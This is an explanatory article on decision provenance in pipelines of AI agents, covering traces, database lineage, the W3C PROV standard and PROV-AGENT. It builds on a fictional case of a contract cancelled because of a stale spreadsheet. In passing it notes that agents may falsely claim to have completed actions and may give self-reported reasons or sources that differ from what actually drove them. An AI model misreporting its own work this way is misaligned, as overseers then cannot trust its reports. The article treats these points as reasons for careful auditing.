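# Decision provenance in pipelines of AI agents

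## An example pipeline and three questions about it

Decision provenance is the practice of keeping and using records that show what led to a decision, what followed from it and who was involved. These records cover the data behind the decision, the versions of any models used, the instructions in force at the time, the intermediate steps and the approvals. Companies now pass some decisions through chains of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can take actions as well as write text. Each agent works from what another one produced, and a person may check the process at only one point. When the chain ends a contract or moves money, the information that prompted the action may have entered several steps earlier. If someone later consults the records to find out why it happened, how much they learn depends on what they mean by "why".

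### Agents, tool calls and context

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, where it can call tools and act on the results. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any operation that ordinary software can perform at the model's request, such as reading a file or sending an email.

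The developer's software, not the model, opens the file, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The software sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives details such as which file to open. The software performs the operation and sends the conversation back to the model with the result added. The model then produces either another tool call, which repeats the cycle, or a final answer. Every request and result passes through the software as text, so the software can easily save a copy. These copies don't record what happens inside the model between one text and the next.

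A model can use only what it learned in training and its context, which is all the text it receives when it produces its next output, including its standing instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Contexts have a maximum length, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the context grows, so developers shorten the context. The software may replace a long history with a summary, or the agent may write notes to a file and read them back later. An agent that does a sub-task for another agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and return a summary of one or two thousand. A fact can therefore be in a company's files, or even in an agent's own earlier context, but missing from the context at the step where it mattered.

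### From one agent to the next

A pipeline is a sequence or network of agents, tools and people in which the output of one becomes the input of another. Developers split work this way mainly to make each step easier. In the simplest pattern in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, each model call processes the output of the call before it. In another, several calls judge the same material, which is rejected if the number of objections reaches a set threshold.

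Splitting the work among agents can leave an agent late in the chain with very little information. *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) describes this problem in early prototypes of a six-agent system for assessing cybersecurity risks. The agent that made recommendations never received the profile of the client organization from the first step, so it would propose things the organization plainly could not do. In response, the developers added a shared store that every agent reads from and writes to.

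Developers usually call a store of this kind shared memory. It sits outside any single agent's context and may outlast the run that filled it (a run is one execution of a pipeline, from request to outcome). *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes each write to shared memory as five items: the agent that wrote, the content, the scope (who may read it), the position in time, and data on where the content came from. If a system handles the last two badly, an agent may keep retrieving the old version of a fact after another agent has updated it. An agent may also retrieve a fact with no writer, source or date attached, so nobody can show how it got into shared memory.

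### A cancelled contract

The following case is fictional. A wholesaler runs its purchasing through a pipeline of AI agents.

1. A monitoring agent reads a stale spreadsheet of deliveries. It writes a memo to shared memory: a certain supplier delivers 9% of its orders late. The true figure is 3%.
2. Two risk agents read the memo and a company rule, which is to avoid suppliers that are late with more than 5% of orders. Each of them flags the supplier.
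3. A planning agent receives the flags. It has to recommend cancelling if there is at least one, and here there are two. Its standing instructions also say to reduce the number of suppliers. It recommends cancelling.
4. A manager reads a one-paragraph summary and approves.
5. An execution agent cancels the contract.

Then the owner asks why.

Firms already buy in roughly this way. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reported that Amazon's marketplace for business software lets companies give agents a budget and set rules for which purchases go to a person. An executive at Vanta, a compliance company, told Shao that agents would increasingly make small purchases alone, while deals of seven figures and up would always involve a human. Agents also negotiate supplier contracts, and companies are still working out how much authority to give them, according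 to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The wholesaler's manager gets only a paragraph, but an agent described in Shao's article by the head of Drata, another compliance company, gives reviewers a way to check its work. When it checks software vendors, it quotes the passage in the vendor's documents that supports each conclusion.

The 9% figure's path through the pipeline is also realistic. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to answer questions about company accounts. The first extracted figures, the second calculated with them, the third turned the calculations into prose, and the fourth reviewed the prose for consistency without access to the accounts. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. In their illustration, the second agent calculates a percentage increase from a false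 cost figure for Boeing, the third writes a sentence about "significant cost headwinds", and the fourth approves it. A separate model, which audited the outputs without the correct figures, caught 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's.

A further experiment used software to compare the text with the correct figures. With a check only at the end, 58.4% of the errors remained, against 60.7% with no check. The difference is small partly because of the experiment's design, which left no agent to act on a correction after the final check. Checking after every handover reduced the share to 16.2%. The models in these experiments are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages will not carry over to current systems. But the wholesaler's manager is in much the same position as the reviewing agent, because someone who sees a coherent paragraph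 and no delivery records can check only whether the paragraph is consistent with itself.

Letting later agents see the original material can help a pipeline recover from an early error. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four small open models on 120 school-maths problems, planting one error in the first stage of a four-stage chain. On the three models where the error did measurable harm, the chain kept between 23% and 37% of its error-free accuracy when each stage saw only the message before it, and about 70% when the later stages also saw the problem. Passing on the full message history helped less, because the history includes the error. Access to the original material would help the wholesaler less than it helped the maths pipeline. A maths problem contains everything a later stage needs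 to work out the answer afresh, whereas risk agents that opened the spreadsheet would find the same stale deliveries.

### Logs and traces

For an answer, the owner can turn first to whatever the software recorded. A log is a time-ordered list of recorded events. The wholesaler's log might have a line for the opening of the spreadsheet and another for the cancellation, with thousands of unrelated lines between them. The trouble with log entries, as OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* explains, is that they usually lack context in the everyday sense, such as where in the program the call came from. (OpenTelemetry is a project that supplies software for recording what other software does.)

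A trace, the linked record of one run, fills that gap. It consists of spans, timed operations that each point to the operation that started them. With AI agents, a trace covers model calls, tool calls, messages and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also counts the model's reasoning, the text in which it sets out its thinking, as part of the trace.

Even a complete trace of the agents' inputs and outputs may contain false statements. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight. The claim is true only if there is a reservation in the database.

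### What the owner might be asking

Suppose the owner has a complete trace of the run, which is a generous assumption. "Why did we cancel?" could still mean three things: what happened, what made the difference, or what reason the firm acted on.

To learn what happened, the owner needs to know who read what, who wrote what, and in which order. The trace is the natural evidence for this, and the field of data lineage deals with following a result back to its inputs. But the trace covers only what the agents encountered during the run. It includes the 9% figure and the name of the spreadsheet, but not the 3% figure, because no agent came across it. Somebody has to compare the memo with up-to-date delivery records and check the contract itself to see whether it really ended. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the information that investigators need into activity logs, documentation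 of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Developers and the companies that deploy agents may be the only ones who hold some of this information.

It is harder to establish what made the difference, because that depends on what would have happened in runs that never took place. The contract might have survived if the spreadsheet had been current, if the wholesaler had used one risk agent instead of two, if nobody had told the planning agent to reduce the number of suppliers, or if the manager had read the delivery records. The trace contains only one run, so it can show that the instruction to reduce suppliers was in the planning agent's context, but not whether the recommendation would have been different without it.

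The owner needs something closer to an experiment for that, such as a replay, which means running the pipeline again from some step with one thing changed and checking the output. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, investigators may likewise have to re-simulate an incident. A single re-run is weak evidence because model outputs vary from run to run, and the manager's part in the process can't be re-run.

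Statistics over many past runs are a poor way to find out why a specific run failed. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the faults in an agent's runs on airline customer-service tasks. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict success from those labels, and ranked the kinds of fault by their weight in the predictions. They say the ranking explains the statistical model's predictions but does not establish what caused a specific run to fail.

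Even if the owner had learned from replays exactly which changes would have saved the contract, it would still make sense to ask for what reason the firm cancelled it. A reason here is a consideration that someone acts on. A stale spreadsheet can change a decision without being anyone's reason for it. The firm's reason might have been that the supplier was late too often, that the company had a rule to avoid such suppliers, or that it wanted fewer suppliers. It is not obvious which, because the risk agents had the rule, the planning agent had the flags and the instruction to reduce suppliers, and the manager who gave the approval had one paragraph.

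The trace contains some of the evidence on this point, such as the instructions each agent received and the summary the manager read, but it leaves out other facts, such as who has the authority to end a contract on the firm's behalf. The planning agent may also have written out its reasons for the recommendation. Chaduvula and colleagues caution against taking such reasons as the answer, because they are self-reported and can differ from what actually drove the behaviour.

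Engineers often read a trace to answer a narrower question. Chaduvula and colleagues list practitioners' questions as "what failed, where, and why", all of which presuppose a failure. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) objects that searching for the faulty step misses agents that reach an acceptable outcome through a questionable or unreliable process, and proposes looking for what drove an action whether or not anything went wrong. The owner's question doesn't presuppose a failure either. If the supplier really had been late with 9% of its orders, there might have been no faulty step, but the owner could still have asked why.

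## Data lineage: which inputs a result came from

Data lineage is a record of the data a result came from and the steps that produced it. It helps answer the owner's question about what happened, and *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) builds its idea of decision provenance on it. Much of the theory comes from database research, which took up the subject in the late 1990s, according to Glavic's *Data Provenance* (2021). *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains that users once trusted databases because they knew who maintained them. When people began copying and combining data online with nobody in overall charge, users needed another way to judge it.

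A database produces its results by explicit rules, so database researchers could define exactly what it means for a result to come from an input, an advantage that researchers studying AI agents lack.

### A watch list in a database

Suppose the wholesaler also uses an ordinary database, without AI, to produce a watch list of suppliers. A database table consists of rows, and a query is an instruction in a formal language that builds a new table from existing ones. The watch-list query matches each row in the contracts table with any rows in the complaints table that have the same supplier (a join). A supplier with at least one match goes on the list. Three rows are relevant to a supplier named Delmar.

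| Row | Table | Supplier | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Contracts | Delmar | Contact: R. Osei |
| y | Complaints | Delmar | Late delivery, March |
| z | Complaints | Delmar | Damaged goods, May |

The watch list gets one row, with Delmar's name and contact. In its simplest form, the lineage of that row is the set of input rows that contributed to it: x, y and z. Cheney and colleagues point out that such a set doesn't show that some of its members are alternatives. Delmar would still be on the list if there were only one of the two complaints.

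The where-provenance of a value is the cell or cells from which the query copied it. "R. Osei" came from the contact cell of row x, so if Osei has left the company, that is the cell to correct. Where-provenance can differ between queries that produce the same watch list. "Delmar" appears in all three rows, and a query that takes the name from the contracts table copies it from x, while one that takes it from the complaints table copies it from y and z. A value that the query calculates, such as a percentage of late orders, has no where-provenance.

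Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished this from why-provenance, which concerns the source data that influenced whether the result exists. Why-provenance consists of witnesses, each a set of input rows that is enough by itself for the query to produce the result. Delmar's place on the list has the witnesses {x, y} and {x, z}. The full set {x, y, z} is also a witness, and so is any larger set that adds rows about other suppliers, so the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database. Buneman and colleagues therefore work with a small collection of witnesses that software can calculate from the query and the data. Every other witness contains a member of that collection.

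### Answering "what if" from the record

How-provenance adds the way in which the query combined the rows. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as an algebraic expression with a letter for each input row. Where the query joins two rows, their letters are multiplied, and where there are alternative routes to the same result, the routes are added. Delmar is on the list because x joins with y or because x joins with z, so the expression is

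xy + xz = x(y + z).

Setting a row to 0 and each remaining row to 1 shows what would happen if that row were missing. Delmar stays on the list if the result is not zero.

| Change | Calculation | Delmar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | Listed, by two routes |
| Delete complaint y | 1 × (0 + 1) = 1 | Still listed |
| Delete both complaints | 1 × (0 + 0) = 0 | Removed |
| Delete contract x | 0 × (1 + 1) = 0 | Removed |

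The record lets us calculate how deleting rows would change a query's result without running the query again. Green and colleagues proved that, for the kinds of query they cover, this calculation always matches what the query would return on the altered data. The answer is exact because the query's rules are known.

A list of contributing rows is not enough to determine which results a deletion will remove. Green and colleagues give an example in which rows r and s both contribute to two results. The expression for the first result is 2r² + rs and for the second 2s² + rs, where a square means that the query used the same row twice. Deleting r removes the first result but not the second. Glavic explains that dependencies alone identify the results a deletion may affect, and that to be certain, one must know how the query combined the inputs.

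The same machinery gives "made the difference" a precise meaning, at least inside a database. Glavic defines a counterfactual cause as a row whose deletion, by itself, removes the result. Contract x is a counterfactual cause, but neither complaint is, even though Delmar is on the list only because of complaints. A broader definition also counts a row if deleting it would remove the result after certain other rows had been deleted. A row's degree of responsibility is then 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other rows that must be deleted first. Contract x scores 1, and each complaint scores 1/2.

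These answers are exact about the query, but they don't show whether complaint y was justified. The basic algebra also covers only queries in which extra data can add results but never remove them. If the wholesaler changed the rule to leave out suppliers that had signed an improvement plan, Delmar's place on the list would depend partly on the absence of a row, which x(y + z) cannot represent. Researchers have worked out extensions for such queries.

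### A language model in place of the query

Now suppose the wholesaler gives the job to an LLM. The context contains the two tables and an instruction to list every supplier that has both a contract and a complaint. The output includes Delmar.

The expression x(y + z) may not hold for a model's output, though a reliable model may well behave as if that were its rule. The sentence stating the rule is only more text in the context, and nothing forces the model to follow it. Complaint z alone might not have been enough, because its wording is mild. Delmar might have been listed with no complaints at all, because of something the model learned in training. No known algebra takes the context and the output and identifies which parts of the context the output needed.

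The same is true of the planning agent in the cancelled-contract case. If its rule that one flag is enough were a database query, the result would have the provenance f + g, where f and g are the two flags, and deleting either flag alone would certainly not have changed the result. But the record of an agent's context doesn't show whether one flag would have been enough, or whether the agent needed any.

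Builders of workflow systems, which pass data through a series of programs, faced this problem long before LLMs. They usually treated each program as a black box and assumed that every output depended on every input. In *Putting Lipstick on Pig*, Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues show the limits of that assumption with a workflow in which car dealers bid for a customer. Each bid depends on the cars in the dealer's lot, recent sales and earlier requests. With black-box records, nobody could tell whether a dealer would still have made the sale without a particular Toyota Prius in the lot. The researchers therefore expressed the programs in a data-processing language with explicit rules, so that the algebra applied again. The bid formula was too complex to express this way, so they still assumed that its output depended on every input. An entire LLM call is likewise too complex to express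 in such rules, so it needs the same assumption.

Database lineage carries over to a model call only as a list of possible sources, which is everything in the context. The list omits whatever the model learned in training. It is most useful for ruling sources out. The true figure of 3% was never in any agent's context, and a private delivery record is unlikely to have been in a model's training data, so the 3% figure played no part in the decision.

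The record is no longer enough to work out which parts of the context were sufficient to produce the output, or whether the output would have been the same without one of them. Where-provenance is also harder to establish. If "9%" appears in both the memo and a risk agent's flag, software can find the match, but that doesn't prove the model copied the figure from the flag.

### Recovering sufficient sets by experiment

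Rerunning the model on less text can sometimes recover a sufficient set of inputs. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a method of doing this for questions about documents. A set of sentences is sufficient if the same model, given the same question and only those sentences, produces an equivalent answer, and it is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. In one of the paper's examples, journalists use LLMs to extract officers' names from police records on the use of force, and need to check the answers without rereading every file.

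This is a witness in the database sense, except that it is found by trial and error. A document with n sentences has 2ⁿ possible subsets, far too many to try. Even removing one sentence at a time took more than two hours on documents averaging 9,000 tokens, and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. Lin and colleagues' system first discards large blocks of text that look irrelevant, as long as the answer stays the same, then tests individual sentences. It finds a minimal set for about the cost of asking the original question.

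It takes less work to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tried this with three models on five collections of documents. The sentences the models picked out were enough to reproduce the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a model's list of its sources still needs testing before anyone relies on it.

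A set that passes the test is weaker evidence than a witness in a database. For queries that the basic algebra covers, a sufficient set of rows always stays sufficient when more rows are added, and Glavic gives a short proof. With LLMs, a sufficient set usually stays sufficient, but not always. When Lin and colleagues added randomly chosen sentences from the same document to minimal sets, the model gave an equivalent answer about 90% of the time. Chance variation between runs explains little of the remaining 10%, because the models were set to pick the most likely next word each time, and repeated runs on identical text nearly always agreed in meaning.

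There may also be more than one sufficient set. Police files often name the same officer in several reports, and any one of them might produce the answer. If the planning agent recommended cancelling when given only the first flag, that would show the flag was enough, but not that the original recommendation depended on it. To test for dependence, someone would have to remove the flag from the original context and replay the step.

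Some sufficient sets are useless as explanations. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. The number 3 alone has the same average, so {3} is a minimal sufficient set, although the calculation used all five numbers. The wholesaler's late-delivery rate has the same problem. Any eleven orders of which one was late give a rate of 9% after rounding, and removing any one of them changes the figure. Those eleven orders would pass the test, but the owner would learn nothing from them about the rest of the spreadsheet. Averages and percentages in general have this problem, and it arises in databases as well.

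### Disclosed and observed capture

Even the list of possible sources exists only if something recorded it. *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection*, by Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to record it. In disclosed capture, the application or its user supplies the provenance, as when the wholesaler's developers write code that attaches the spreadsheet's name to each memo. In observed capture, the platform beneath the application records what the application does and derives the provenance from that. Braun and colleagues built an observed-capture system into Linux. It records which files each program reads and writes, along with details such as the software libraries in use.

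Observed capture needs no cooperation from the application, but the platform has no information about what the operations mean. It therefore has to record everything that might matter, and some of the resulting links are false. If a program reads files A and B and then writes file C, the record links C to both, even if B had no effect on C. Over a long run, these false links can make nearly everything seem to depend on everything before it.

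Disclosed capture can include the meaning of a step, such as the exact analysis a scientist ran, but it works only inside tools whose developers have built it in. Braun and colleagues describe a researcher who uses GenePattern, a biomedical research program that records its own analyses, and who "fixes" an input file in another program. GenePattern has no record of the change, so two identical analyses of what appears to be the same file give different results for no visible reason.

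The two kinds of record are most useful together. *Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues) gives an example in which a web browser records the site that a virus came from, and the storage system records the files that the virus affected. An investigator must join the two records to get from the site to the damaged files. Joining them is easier if both use the same vocabulary, which the W3C PROV standard is partly meant to provide.

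For an AI agent, the most complete form of observed capture is a saved copy of the whole context, but it makes every sentence in that context look equally relevant to the output. A developer's code or the agent itself can add disclosed links. For instance, the agent might end its memo with "source: deliveries spreadsheet". But the agent's link is a model's account of its own sources, like the lists of sentences that often failed to reproduce the answer. The platform's record can show that the agent opened the spreadsheet before it wrote the memo, but not that the 9% came from there.

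## The W3C PROV standard and its extension to AI agents

PROV is a standard vocabulary for provenance records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) set up a working group for it in 2011 and published the resulting twelve documents on 30 April 2013, according to Dublin Core, an organization that maintains standards for describing data.

Such a standard could help the wholesaler because its records may come from several places. One vendor's system might hold the deliveries spreadsheet, another's might run the agents, and the manager might approve by email. If every system can export its records in the same vocabulary, software can join them into a provenance graph, a network of data, steps and actors with links showing how they are related.

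### Entities, activities and PROV agents

PROV has three basic types, which Moreau and Missier (2013) define in *PROV-DM*. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, so a span in a trace would count as one. A PROV agent is anything that bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The planning agent, the manager and the wholesaler itself can all be PROV agents.

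Because an entity has fixed aspects, a file that changes is several entities, one for each version. If someone updates the spreadsheet after the monitoring agent reads it, the updated version is a different entity. A record that names only the file would not show that the agent read the old version.

Seven core relations link the three types. The table below uses six of them to describe the cancelled contract. A full record would also cover the second risk agent and the summary that the manager read.

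| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(monitoring, spreadsheet)` | The monitoring step read the spreadsheet. |
| `wasGeneratedBy(memo, monitoring)` | The monitoring step produced the memo. |
| `wasAttributedTo(memo, monitoringAgent)` | The monitoring agent bears some responsibility for the memo. |
| `used(riskCheck, memo)` | The risk check read the memo. |
| `wasGeneratedBy(flag, riskCheck)` | The risk check produced a flag. |
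| `used(planning, flag)` | The planning step read the flag. |
| `wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, planning)` | The planning step produced the recommendation. |
| `wasAssociatedWith(planning, planningAgent, instructions)` | The planning agent had a role in the planning step and relied on its standing instructions. |
| `wasAssociatedWith(review, manager)` | The manager had a role in the review. |
| `wasInformedBy(cancelling, review)` | The cancelling step used something that the review produced, in this case the approval. |
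| `actedOnBehalfOf(executionAgent, wholesaler, cancelling)` | The execution agent cancelled the contract on the wholesaler's behalf. |

The table lists the planning agent's instructions as a plan, which PROV defines as an entity that represents the actions or steps an agent intends to take to achieve some goal. PROV doesn't specify what form a plan must take, so a page of instructions can qualify. Since a plan is an entity, the record can also include its history, such as who added the line about reducing the number of suppliers. Naming a plan doesn't show that the agent followed it. If a record names no plan, either there was none or nobody identified it, so an auditor can't conclude that the agent had no instructions.

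The `actedOnBehalfOf` relation is similarly limited. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for the head of department, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the record doesn't show how much responsibility each one bears. Someone would still have to check whether the wholesaler really gave its execution agent the authority to end contracts.

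### Use, derivation and influence

The table leaves out the seventh relation, `wasDerivedFrom`, which links a new entity to an older one that was transformed, updated or built on to make it. The monitoring step used the spreadsheet and generated the memo, but that isn't enough to show that the memo was derived from the spreadsheet. Moreau and Missier describe an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, yet we wouldn't normally say that the picture derives from the paint. For a derivation, the older entity must also have affected the new one in some way, and PROV deliberately leaves open how to establish that.

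*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) lists the inferences that software may draw from a PROV record. If a record says that one entity was derived from another through a named activity, software may infer that the activity used the older entity and generated the newer one. No rule lets software infer a derivation just because an activity used one entity and generated another. Somebody therefore has to assert that the memo came from the spreadsheet, whether that is the monitoring agent, its developer or an investigator who has compared the figures.

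Software can infer `wasInformedBy`, because the relation means only that one activity used something another activity generated. In the wholesaler's record, the monitoring step informed the risk check and the risk check informed the planning step, but this doesn't mean that anything from the monitoring step reached the planning step. PROV doesn't fix the order in which a step reads and writes, so the risk agent could have written its flag before opening the memo, and every statement in the table would still be true. Recording each model call as a separate activity removes the uncertainty about order, because a model receives its whole context before it produces any output.

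PROV also has a general relation called `wasInfluencedBy`. Moreau and Missier define influence as the capacity to have an effect on something by means of usage, generation, delegation or one of the other specific relations. The rules let software infer influence from any of these, so a user can search for everything connected with a step without naming each relation. An inferred influence is not evidence that something made a difference. If the record includes `used(planning, flag)`, the flag counts as an influence on the planning step even if the model's output didn't depend on it. Influence is also not transitive. The spreadsheet influenced the monitoring step, which influenced the memo, but the rules don't let software infer that the spreadsheet influenced the memo.

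### What makes a record valid

Cheney and colleagues also set out constraints that a valid PROV record must satisfy, of four kinds:

- Uniqueness constraints rule out conflicting details, such as two different start times for one activity.
- Type constraints work out from each statement whether a name refers to an entity, an activity or a PROV agent.
- Impossibility constraints reject certain combinations, such as a name that refers to both an entity and an activity.
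- Ordering constraints require a possible sequence of events. If one statement derives the memo from the spreadsheet and another derives the spreadsheet from the memo, the record is invalid, because each would have to exist before the other.

The ordering check doesn't use clock times, because different systems' clocks may disagree. A record that puts the memo's creation at 9:05 and the risk agent's first use of it at 9:03 is still valid, though software may flag the times as suspicious.

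A record is valid here if it is consistent, so a valid record can be false. If the wholesaler's record wrongly attributed the memo to the planning agent, it would still pass every check.

PROV uses bundles to track who vouches for which statements. A bundle is a named set of statements that is itself an entity, so it can have its own provenance. The software that runs the agents could put its `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` statements in one bundle, and the monitoring agent's claim that its memo derives from the spreadsheet could go in another, attributed to that agent. A reader could then trust the two bundles to different degrees. However, the validity check treats each bundle separately, so two bundles that give different start times for the same review can both pass.

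### PROV-AGENT

PROV has no specific terms for a prompt or a model call. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover both. According to the paper, some agent software already saves prompts and responses but typically stores them separately from the workflow's other records, which makes it hard to trace how a model's answer affected later results.

The extension defines an `AIAgent` as a kind of PROV agent. It records each run of an agent's tool as an activity called `AgentTool` and each call to a model as an activity called `AIModelInvocation`. A model call uses a `Prompt` and an `AIModel`, which holds the model's name, provider and settings, and it generates a `ResponseData` entity. In the paper's example, the tool is a function that calls a model, so `wasInformedBy` links the tool's run to the model call. Ordinary steps and data go in the same graph, so a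 search can trace a final result back through an agent's decision to the measurements behind it.

Developers capture this information by adding two pieces of code. A decorator, which is a line placed above a function, records the function's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's details. This first version records only the agent's identifier and name, but the vocabulary allows more detail, such as the version of each tool.

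Souza and colleagues apply PROV-AGENT to a metal-printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A 3D printer builds a metal part layer by layer while sensors collect data. A physics model simulates the effects of possible control decisions for the coming layers, and another program scores the options. An AI agent based on GPT-4o then chooses among them, taking its earlier decisions into account. A print can have thousands of layers, and one bad decision may affect every layer after it.

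The records are meant to answer four questions:

1. Which input data led an agent to a particular decision?
2. How did the decision influence what the workflow did next?
3. Which later outputs did it affect?
4. Where did erroneous data come from, and through which decisions and tasks did it spread?

The evaluation consists of five example queries on a workflow that mimics the printing one, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. It shows that the graph can return answers, but doesn't measure how often they are correct or complete.

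The questions are also worded more strongly than the links justify. To find how a decision influenced later ones, the query follows `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links from layer to layer, up to the last layer. Each decision is an input to the next, so the query will find a path even if the earlier decision had no effect on the later one.

A path through the graph also doesn't show the options the workflow didn't choose. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that a record of task B following task A doesn't explain why the workflow went to B instead of C. Alnasir wants the record to include at least the model's version, its input, the decision rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. This works well where ordinary code compares a model's score with a threshold, but less well for the planning agent, because its one-flag rule is only text in its context.

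### Nine relations in four families

A record of agents' decisions needs finer distinctions if `used` can cover both a document that had no effect on a model's decision and one that changed it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent traces, proposes nine relations, grouped into four families by the kind of evidence that would establish each one.

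| Family | Relation | When it holds | Example from the cancelled contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural dependence | Use | The software supplied an item to a step. | The planning step received both flags. |
| | Generate | A step produced an item. | The planning step produced the recommendation. |
| | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place. | Someone overwrites the memo in shared memory with the 3% figure. |
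| Content derivation | Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's. | The agent calculated the memo's 9% from the spreadsheet. |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all. | The approval set off the cancellation. |
| | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without a certain item or earlier step. | Without the flags, the planning agent would have recommended keeping the supplier. |
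| Semantic support | Support | One item's content, taken as given, is a good enough reason to accept a claim or take a step. | A 9% late rate supports the claim that the supplier exceeds the 5% limit. |
| | Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true. | Current delivery records, at 3%, contradict the memo. |
| | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority means that an item can no longer justify anything. | Once somebody checks those records, the memo is no longer a basis for a flag. |

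A false item can still support another. The memo's false figure supports the flag because anyone who accepted 9% would have to agree that the supplier was over the limit. Support and contradiction also don't depend on what the agents read. The current delivery records contradict the memo even though no agent opened them. Dates do matter, because if the memo had given 9% as last year's rate, a rate of 3% today would not contradict it.

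Content can also derive from a source that doesn't support it. If the monitoring agent had misread an accurate spreadsheet, its memo would still derive from the spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet would not support it. Wang and colleagues don't link steps that merely follow one another in time. If the graph has no link between two neighbouring steps, one may still depend on the other, but nobody has established that it does.

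### Instrumented, inferred and declared links

Wang and colleagues also label each link in a recorded run as instrumented, inferred or declared, depending on where it came from. Instrumented links are those recorded by the software that runs the agents. Inferred links are judgments made afterwards by a person or a model. Declared links are the agent's own reports, such as a citation or a line reading "source: deliveries spreadsheet". Declared links are the weakest, because an agent may cite a passage it didn't use, or one that doesn't support its claim.

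Use and Generate links are always instrumented. Derive, Support, Contradict and Invalidate links are always inferred or declared, because they require somebody to compare contents. Update and Trigger links may be instrumented or inferred, depending on the system. For example, the software can record an Update directly if the memory store keeps numbered versions of each item.

Parts of the same graph therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Anyone with the log can check that the planning step received two flags. But to judge whether the memo supports a flag, annotators must first agree on how strong a reason must be to count as support. Wang and colleagues object to giving a whole graph a single accuracy score because it would mix repeatable checks with judgement calls.

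### Why a log cannot show dependence

Depend-on links are always inferred. Wang and colleagues write that a log can show that one agent sent another a message, but "never that the outcome would have differed without it". The log records only the run that took place, and more detailed logging, even of each token, only adds facts about that run. Evidence of dependence has to come from elsewhere, such as a replay or software that tracks how information flows between inputs and actions.

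Steps that ordinary code starts are an exception. If the wholesaler's software launches the execution agent only when an approval arrives, the code guarantees that there would have been no cancellation without an approval, so the software can record the Trigger link directly. Similarly, database provenance can answer "what if" questions because the rules are explicit. The argument about logs applies fully where a model made the choice, as the planning agent did.

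Wang and colleagues recommend logging whole steps and spending the rest of an audit system's budget on making those steps replayable and on a careful procedure for human or model annotators. A log of every token would cost more without providing either Depend-on or Support links. They add that naming an agent as responsible for an outcome is a claim about dependence, so an auditor should report it as inferred, not as recorded in the log.

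### Gaps in existing research

The survey covers 71 works, which Wang and colleagues found by following citations from 15 starting points, including PROV. The works include 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and three standards or specifications. Few of the systems in these works combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, debugging and recovering from errors. None of the 25 entries in the survey's catalogue of benchmarks tests the complete chain, which runs from evidence and tool outputs through memory to the final answer, and then to its outside effects and any repair.

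The third gap is that no system in their comparison is reported to protect its traces against later changes. This hardly matters for debugging, because the people who read a trace are usually the people who produced it. But an outside auditor of the wholesaler would have to trust that nobody had edited the log. A digital signature could help detect edits, but it would not correct a mistaken Support link.

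Better benchmarks would need an agreed way to score provenance graphs, which doesn't yet exist. Careful annotators can draw different graphs of the same run because they may disagree, for example, about whether a document that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues suggest either accepting any graph from an agreed set or scoring each link separately and giving less weight to disputed ones, but they don't choose between the two.

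These findings are more reliable for the works reviewed than for the whole field. The researchers selected and coded the works themselves, without an independent second coder, and they caution that a system's absence from their tables doesn't mean that nothing like it exists. The evidence that few systems serve several uses is especially weak because the comparison lists only each system's main use.

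### The case for a shared standard

Wang and colleagues also find that existing tools record different things in different forms, and they call for a common scheme. PROV is a natural starting point, and their Use, Generate and Derive come from it. PROV-AGENT shows how to extend PROV while keeping the shared part intact. Software that supports only PROV could still trace a model call back to its prompt, because the call is an ordinary PROV activity, linked to the prompt by an ordinary `used` relation.

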